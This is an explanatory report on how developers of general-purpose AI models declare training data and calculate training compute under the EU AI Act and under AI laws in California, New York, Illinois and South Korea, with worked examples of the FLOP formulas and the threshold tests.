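# Declaring Training Data Classes and Attesting Training Compute for Regulated AI Models

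## What developers are asked to declare, and why

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly have to disclose what kinds of data they trained each model on and how much computation the training took. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal consequences to both for general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of these models must publish a summary of the content they used for training and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, according to European Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", its term for the risks of the most capable models, and the developer takes on further duties.

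### How developers train a model

A general-purpose model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each one sets the strength of a connection in a layered neural network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training finds good values for the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, several of which use data.

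Developers begin by collecting raw material, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. They remove duplicates and harmful content, and can also remove copyrighted works, private information or examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers measure the size of a text dataset in tokens, and the largest contain dozens of trillions.

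Pre-training comes next. For a language model, the software takes a stretch of text, computes the model's prediction of the next token, measures how wrong the prediction was (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond to users in a helpful or appropriate way.

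Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or an automatic check score them, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Training itself therefore generates some of the training data. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that the latest "reasoning" models rely more on reinforcement learning with synthetic data, often extracted from other AI systems. After release, developers often gather user feedback and fine-tune the model again.

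All of these steps come down to multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number performed during training. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s at top speed, and more in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

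Total training compute depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb, refined later with the counting rules, is six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law blog Inside Privacy.

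### Why regulators ask about compute and data

Regulators want to know what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Nobody can test this until the model exists, and even then the tests are a weak guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. A regulator who waits for good evidence about capabilities will often get it after the public has the model.

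According to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because they have to plan training and allocate chips in advance. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. Early notice matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the authorities can do less once anyone can download the weights.

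Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) set out a typical timeline for how well a developer can predict a model's training compute, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have but is very uncertain about the total compute. Small-scale experiments narrow the estimate two to six weeks before the start. When the developer commits its chips to the run, between two weeks and a few days beforehand, it can estimate the total with high confidence. It knows the exact total only when training ends, typically two to six months after the start. Erben, Negele and colleagues inferred much of this timeline from the economics of spending so much money, and they say that companies keep their processes private.

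Training compute is useful as an early measure because it is related to capability. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute reach a lower loss, a pattern they call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a model that performs better can do more harm when someone misuses it or it fails. None of these three links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and would use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

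Their case for the filter is also practical. Compute is a single number, and for a given training method a developer cannot cut it without getting a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a score on a particular test while giving up little. Compute also tracks spending. Using an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final large run. A threshold at that level leaves out most universities and small firms. Whether 10^25 is still the right level is disputed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments have urged an update, but the Commission has not committed to one.

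Unlike compute, training data is only partly a proxy. For a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books, or someone whose private messages may have ended up in a dataset, the data itself is the issue. These copyright and privacy problems can arise as easily with a small model as with a large one, which is a good reason for data duties to apply regardless of compute.

Training data is a proxy for a model's capability and danger. The EU AI Act's criteria for the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset, as well as the compute. Hazardous material in the dataset is a reason to test for hazardous skills. The dataset's contents also affect how much to trust test scores, because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

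A developer can know all this before release because it chose or generated the data, but it may know its data less well than its compute. A finance department tracks every chip-hour, while a web scrape can contain almost anything, and reinforcement-learning data does not exist until the run is under way.

### Who reads the declarations

Members of the public get the least detail. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Authors and publishers want to learn from it whether their works were used in training and whether the developer respected any objection they had registered. They cannot rely on the AI Office to find this out, because under *Recital 108* of the EU AI Act it monitors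 whether the developer has met its duties but does not verify the training data or assess it work by work. The summary also covers only training content. Bruegel points out that the Act's copyright provisions do not cover material a model retrieves to answer a question, such as a newspaper article.

Regulators want to know which duties apply to a model and what is about to reach the market. Besides the notification, developers of general-purpose models must draw up a technical file, except for some openly released models. According to Erben and colleagues, the file must cover compute, training time, the design of the model and of its training process, and known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office and national authorities can request information from it.

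A company that builds on someone else's model has to answer to its own customers for something it did not make. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* entitles the company to information on the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer curated it. A firm that makes software for hospitals, for example, would want to know how much medical text the data contained, which languages that text was in, and whether the developer had the right to use it. The firm could learn little of this from the total training compute.

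### Declaration, attestation and verification

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the European threshold. The developer tells the regulator that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and no user data.

That sentence is a declaration. The developer made it, and so far the regulator has only the developer's word.

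An attestation adds a signature that other people can check. The head of training might sign the compute figure or, better, the chips in the data centre might produce signed records of their work during the run. A digital signature shows who or what issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the record is true.

Verification means that someone other than the developer tests the claim. An inspector might ask the cloud company for its rental records. Ten thousand A100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would need about twelve weeks to perform 9 × 10^24 operations. If the records showed that the run used those chips for twenty weeks, the developer would have to explain the extra eight. To check the claim about training data, the inspector would have to examine the data, or at least trustworthy records of it.

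Writers do not always distinguish attestation from verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, for example, defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". The board lists four methods: human audits, software that leaves a hard-to-falsify trail, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protections.

Current regimes rely on developers' own reports, as the board observes of the EU, the United States and China. The board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. European regulators can demand documents and compare them with one another, but Erben and colleagues warn that this would not expose a developer who falsified them consistently. Direct proof would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

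### Three questions for any claim

**Is it accurate?** An honest developer can get the number wrong. Training compute is usually estimated either from the chips used or from the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference doesn't matter for a model far from the threshold, but it could put this one over, since 1.4 times 9 × 10^24 is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. The accuracy of "no user data" depends on what "user data" means. The developer may have left out every conversation and still have trained on users' ratings of answers.

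The declared compute figure may be accurate for the run it describes but incomplete, because it leaves out other work that counts. Post-training compute was once often around 1 per cent of the pre-training total, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 20 per cent of the whole compute budget for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If the example developer had reported only pre-training and then used the same share for post-training, the true total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. A developer could also conceal an entire training run.

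Completeness is harder still for the data claim, because the developer is claiming that no training data is missing from the list. One forgotten folder of chat logs makes that claim false. An inspector can check every file on the list and still not learn about one that was left off.

Even a full and accurate set of records might describe a different model from the one on sale. The developer may have fine-tuned the model again after filing them, perhaps on its users' conversations, and kept the old name. A product may also contain several models, as ChatGPT does. Its models differ in size and capability, so a statement about one gives little information about the others. Erben and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as companies update models continually and build new ones out of parts of old ones.

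The regulator needs to link the records to one particular file of weights. The developer can supply part of this link by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights, which would no longer match if anyone changed them. Someone still has to check that the training described in the records produced those weights, and that the product customers use is running them.

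## Finding out which duties apply

Before declaring anything, a developer has to work out which laws cover its model. In Europe, that depends mainly on training compute. In the United States, the laws come from individual states, three of which use tests based on both training compute and the company's revenue.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without setting a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold as a shortcut, because the Commission did not think it feasible to list every task such a model should perform. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, including speech and computer code, or images or video from text.

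The figure of 10^23 FLOP goes back to a recital in the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had first proposed a different figure. Some of its example models fell below 10^23 FLOP, but it decided that they were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

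The test is only indicative, and it can wrongly include or exclude a model. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes the test, but it is not a general-purpose model because transcribing speech is a single narrow task. The Commission takes the same view of models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or write songs. A chess program or a weather model fails the test regardless of its training compute, because it generates none of the listed outputs.

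A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose in the exceptional case that it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines give no example of such a model. The most likely example seems to be a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, and its developer would have to decide alone whether it qualifies. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

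### Who has to comply

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and even if it paid another firm to build the model. Offering the model as a download, as a chatbot or over the internet counts as putting it on the market. Internal use can also count, if the model is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that wants to avoid the duties has to clearly exclude the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that firm becomes the provider.

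According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider that publishes a model under an open licence does not have to write the technical file or the documentation for companies that build on the model, and a foreign provider does not need a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data. Many licences that people call open would not qualify. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk.

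### The 10^25 presumption and the notice

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can expire before training has begun. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run and notify the Commission if it is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A provider may not have a confident estimate until shortly before the run, but a company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't need one. Even if its estimate were five times too high, the model would still exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the company would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

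A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting compute as long as it is developing the model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pre-training, including work after release, as development of the same model. A round of reinforcement learning a year after launch could therefore push the model over the threshold and start the two-week deadline.

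The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. The guidelines do not require any information about training data at this stage. If a provider fails to give a required notice, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. Its power to fine applies from 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

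### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, but it has to send its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof.

One way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider would submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size and how the data was selected. The level that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have a fair case in 2026, when the largest runs had probably passed 10^26. The Commission will take into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the same argument would be much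 weaker at 9 × 10^25.

The provider could instead accept that the model is highly capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Pointing to safeguards would not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The guidelines do not suggest an argument that would succeed, and none is obvious.

A provider that contests must still comply with all its duties until the Commission tells it that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. An acceptance can lapse, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the information behind the decision was wrong or seriously incomplete. If the Commission designated the model based on its own assessment, the provider can ask for a reassessment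 after six months but must give new reasons.

### Changing someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

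For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $9 million at the optimistic chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. For a model at the bottom of the general-purpose range, a third is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost only about $23,000, which many small firms could afford. The Commission answers that compute rises with the amount of data as well as model size. A company would need to train a one-billion-parameter model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the one-third threshold, and few customers have that much text. This reasoning holds for ordinary fine-tuning but is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute, which would equal a quarter of all the compute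 used before it. An outside company doing the same work on another firm's model would be just under the threshold.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. A company modifying a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore use almost four times as much compute before becoming a provider if it knew that figure than if it did not. Developers of the largest models may be leaving their customers with a stricter test by keeping their compute totals secret.

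A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier has to send its own notification.

### The American state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier models", which are models for general use trained on a broad dataset with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company comes under the law once it starts training with the intention of passing the threshold, so it may have duties well before it gets there.

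A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

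The transparency report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to include the compute total. A Californian official who suspected that a company had passed 10^26 without admitting it could not confirm this from the report. The legislature seems to have been aware of the problem, since California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

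New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it, copying California's definitions almost word for word. The amended law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. To work with a frontier model there, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

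New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. It replaced the old test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. This helps well-funded start-ups. A company that spent $200 million on a training run but had hardly any customers would have met the old cost test, but it is not a large developer under the new one.

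Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act uses the same figures for compute and revenue. Large developers need a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and a published framework and yearly independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them.

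California, New York and Illinois have no rule like Europe's one-third test. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. This is less certain in Illinois, where the wording is looser.

California's training data law, *California Assembly Bill 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, has no compute or revenue test. It covers any generative AI system released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The developer had to post documentation about the training data by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system performs, so a small company that adapts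 someone else's model can also have to post documentation. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26. Under the draft described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system had to reach that total and meet the science ministry's criteria. The final decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

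### When the data changes the threshold

Each of these laws applies the same compute threshold whatever the training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a lower threshold for biological data. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, or more than 10^23 if they were trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the strings of letters that stand for DNA or proteins. Specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so a general threshold would have missed the ones that might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

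The order did not define "primarily". Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 600 billion letters of DNA and 400 billion tokens of scientific English. Each DNA letter is one token, so 60 per cent of the tokens are biological. But a DNA letter takes up one byte and an English token takes up about four, so the dataset is 27 per cent biological when measured in bytes.

The share of DNA can be different again when measured by compute. If the company trains on the English twice and the DNA once, the model processes 800 billion tokens of English and 600 billion of DNA, so about 43 per cent of the compute goes on DNA. The whole run takes roughly 1.7 × 10^23 operations, so the company would have had to report it if the government counted tokens in the dataset, but not if it counted bytes or compute.

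A company could also change the answer by dividing the same data into tokens differently. Some genomic models use blocks of six DNA letters as tokens. Doing that here would reduce the 600 billion tokens to 100 billion, and the biological share of the tokens to 20 per cent.

Any measure based on shares also works poorly for large general models. A developer might train a chatbot on ordinary text using 10^25 operations, then train it on DNA using another 2 × 10^23. Only 2 per cent of its training would be biological, so the lower threshold would not apply, even though the DNA training alone used twice the compute that would make a purely biological model reportable. It would make more sense to count the compute used on biological data, whatever its share of the total. The chatbot would then be reportable, but the 20-billion-parameter model would not, because its DNA training took only about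 7 × 10^22 operations.

### Three invented models

| Rule | Compute test | Other tests | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Commission can also designate | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
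| EU, modified model | More than a third of the original's compute (indicative) | Fixed figures if the original's compute is unknown | As for other general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; a link to New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
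| California AB 2013 | None | Generative system released since 2022 and available to Californians | 1 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if data is primarily biological sequences | None | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

A start-up plans to train a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2027 and sell it in Europe and across the United States. It must notify the Commission as soon as it can foresee the total, and it is unlikely to succeed in contesting the presumption because that total is twenty times the threshold. Before launch, it must also publish the notice required by California's AB 2013. Its revenue was $300 million in 2026, so throughout 2027 it is a frontier developer under the state laws but not a large one. If it earns $700 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028. It then needs a safety framework and disclosure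 statements in New York and Illinois, even though the model has not changed.

A medical software company takes an openly released model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and trains it with another 3 × 10^24 on medical text. That is more than a third of the original compute, so in the EU the company becomes a provider. The Commission also counts the compute used to train the original model, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. This is above the 10^25 threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. If it had used 2.5 × 10^24 instead, the total would still have been above 10^25, but nobody would have had to notify because the company would have used less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test is only indicative, though, and the Commission could decide that it was wrong in this case. The model is far below the American compute thresholds. AB 2013 might not apply either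 if only hospital doctors use the product, because the law does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public.

Finally, a university spin-out trains a protein-design model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, entirely on biological sequences, and lets anyone download it. The model generates no language, images or video, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative test. Its training compute is far below 10^26 FLOP, and the state laws would probably exclude it even above that figure because they cover only models trained on a broad dataset for general use. Executive Order 14110 would have required a report however the government measured "primarily". Today the spin-out probably needs only an AB 2013 notice, and that depends on whether a protein sequence counts as the kind of synthetic content described in that law.

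## Counting the training compute

The European Commission put its counting rules in an annex to the 2025 guidelines. A developer decides which work belongs in the total, estimates how many operations each piece of work took, and adds them up. It must also record its method, assumptions and how uncertain the result is.

The annex defines training compute in two ways. To check whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For a model outside the systemic-risk category, the developer counts only the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two correct totals, and a developer whose model is near 10^25 FLOP has to use the larger one.

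Suppose a developer trains a language model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning every parameter helps process every token. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic (written by an AI model).

### The two formulas

The architecture formula estimates compute from the design of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens count again each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

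The factor of 6 comes from the two passes that the software makes for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations per parameter, because the software multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error, takes four. For each layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Erben and colleagues count only four operations in total for a frozen parameter, one that the developer holds fixed while training the others, because the software can skip calculating how the error depends on that parameter.

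For the example model, 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware formula starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Suppose the developer used 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 35 days, or about 3 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the chips averaged 40 per cent of that. Multiplying the four values gives about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 2 per cent more than the architecture formula gave. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

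Chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so the switch would not change the example's total of 9.6 × 10^24 operations. But it would double H, the peak speed, so at the same utilisation the run would take about 17.5 days instead of 35. A developer who still entered the 16-bit speed would calculate only half the actual compute.

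Erben and colleagues also favour counting operations equally at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either. They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. For BitNet, they suggest lowering the factor of 6 to as little as 0.16, based on the energy it saves. But an addition is still an operation however little energy it uses, and the Commission's rule does not seem to allow such a discount.

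The Commission lets developers use either formula, or another method. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both results and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two results' product. In the example, the geometric mean would be 9.7 × 10^24, so using it would make no difference. Having both figures is useful because a large gap between them can reveal a mistake.

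### What goes into the total

The total so far is about 4 per cent below the threshold, but it excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic data. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model that also has 200 billion parameters generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best trillion. Generating all 5 trillion took 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the cumulative total to 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

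Counting the discarded text takes the total above 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. If the developer in this example had to count only the trillion tokens it kept, generation would have added 4 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would have been exactly 10^25. The presumption applies only above that figure.

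The developer may also have to count the compute used to process the prompts. If the model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages of about the same length, processing those pages would have taken nearly another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The annex does not mention prompts, but it includes the forward passes used to generate the data, and the model has to process a prompt before it can generate a response.

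| Work | Counts? | Reason given in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | Yes | It contributes directly to capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to select from |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
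| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training a parent model for distillation (teaching one model to imitate another) | No | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No | None |
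| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) | No | It only saves memory |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. If the example developer had first generated 3 trillion tokens with a badly written prompt and thrown them all away, the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP used would not count, because it was a failed experiment. The compute used to generate the 4 trillion tokens that the developer rejected from the successful batch does count.

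The exclusion for public data looks easy to exploit. It exists because a developer may not be able to recognise synthetic text that it finds on the internet, but the rule does not say that somebody else must have generated the text. If the example developer published all 5 trillion tokens, it could argue that its total had fallen back to 9.6 × 10^24. Publishing them would give its competitors a large dataset, which might be enough to deter it.

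For distillation, the exclusion covers only the training of the parent model. If the parent generates private text to train the new model, the forward passes that produce the text seem to count, as they do for other synthetic data. A developer that buys this text from another company may have to guess the size of the model that generated it.

Erben and colleagues would have left most synthetic data out. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic text does neither. A developer can store the text and use it to train other models, much like text written by people, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated it. Under their test, the example stays at 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. They acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic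 data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital.

A similar disagreement concerns models made by combining other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Under the Commission's annex, the developer counts the compute used to train all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

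The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, but no change is apparent so far. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but describes no new way of counting. The Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. The AI Office has also published answers to frequent questions, including some on compute thresholds. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue. A developer unsure about its prompts or bought data can probably raise the question in those discussions.

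### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the example developer reports 1.16 × 10^25, the true total could be from 8.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25.

This leaves a wide band, from about 7.7 × 10^24 to about 1.43 × 10^25, in which the reported estimate does not show whether the true total is above or below the 10^25 threshold. If the estimate is as accurate as it should be, a model reported below that band is under the threshold, and a model reported above it is over.

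The annex requires the developer to include the 5 trillion synthetic tokens it generated and to document its assumptions. If the developer left them out and reported 9.6 × 10^24, the true total would be 21 per cent higher than the reported figure. That is within the margin, but the margin is for quantities a developer cannot estimate precisely, and this developer knows how many tokens it generated. Because it must document its assumptions, the omission ought to be visible in its records.

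Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule, under which developers could skip detailed tracking of small items that together made up less than 20 per cent of the total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. Generating the synthetic data took 17 per cent of the example's total, so it would have qualified. The Commission did not adopt this rule.

An honest developer's estimate can also fall outside the 30 per cent margin. The two formulas in Erben and colleagues' comparison differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer that uses only one of them cannot be sure that its estimate is within the margin. The duty to notify begins when the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. A developer whose best estimate is 9.6 × 10^24, with a real uncertainty of 30 per cent, does not yet know that its model will meet the threshold, but would be wise to refine the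 estimate as training goes on.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token.

Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Suppose the example model had 200 billion parameters but used only 40 billion for each token. Training would take 6 × 40 billion × 8 trillion, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the dense figure. If the model that generated the synthetic data had the same design, the compute for generating that data would also fall to a fifth, and the total would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

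The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but it gives the formula only for dense models. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which leaves out inactive experts. A developer who used the dense formula for a model with inactive experts could report five times the compute it actually used and take on duties that do not apply to it.

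### Long texts

The architecture formula leaves out some of the compute used by the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with the tokens before it, so the compute per token rises with the length of the text.

According to a footnote in the annex, a model is large enough for the simple formula if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. The Commission can't have meant this, because a twelfth of a 131,000-token input is about 11,000, and any language model these rules might cover has far more parameters than that.

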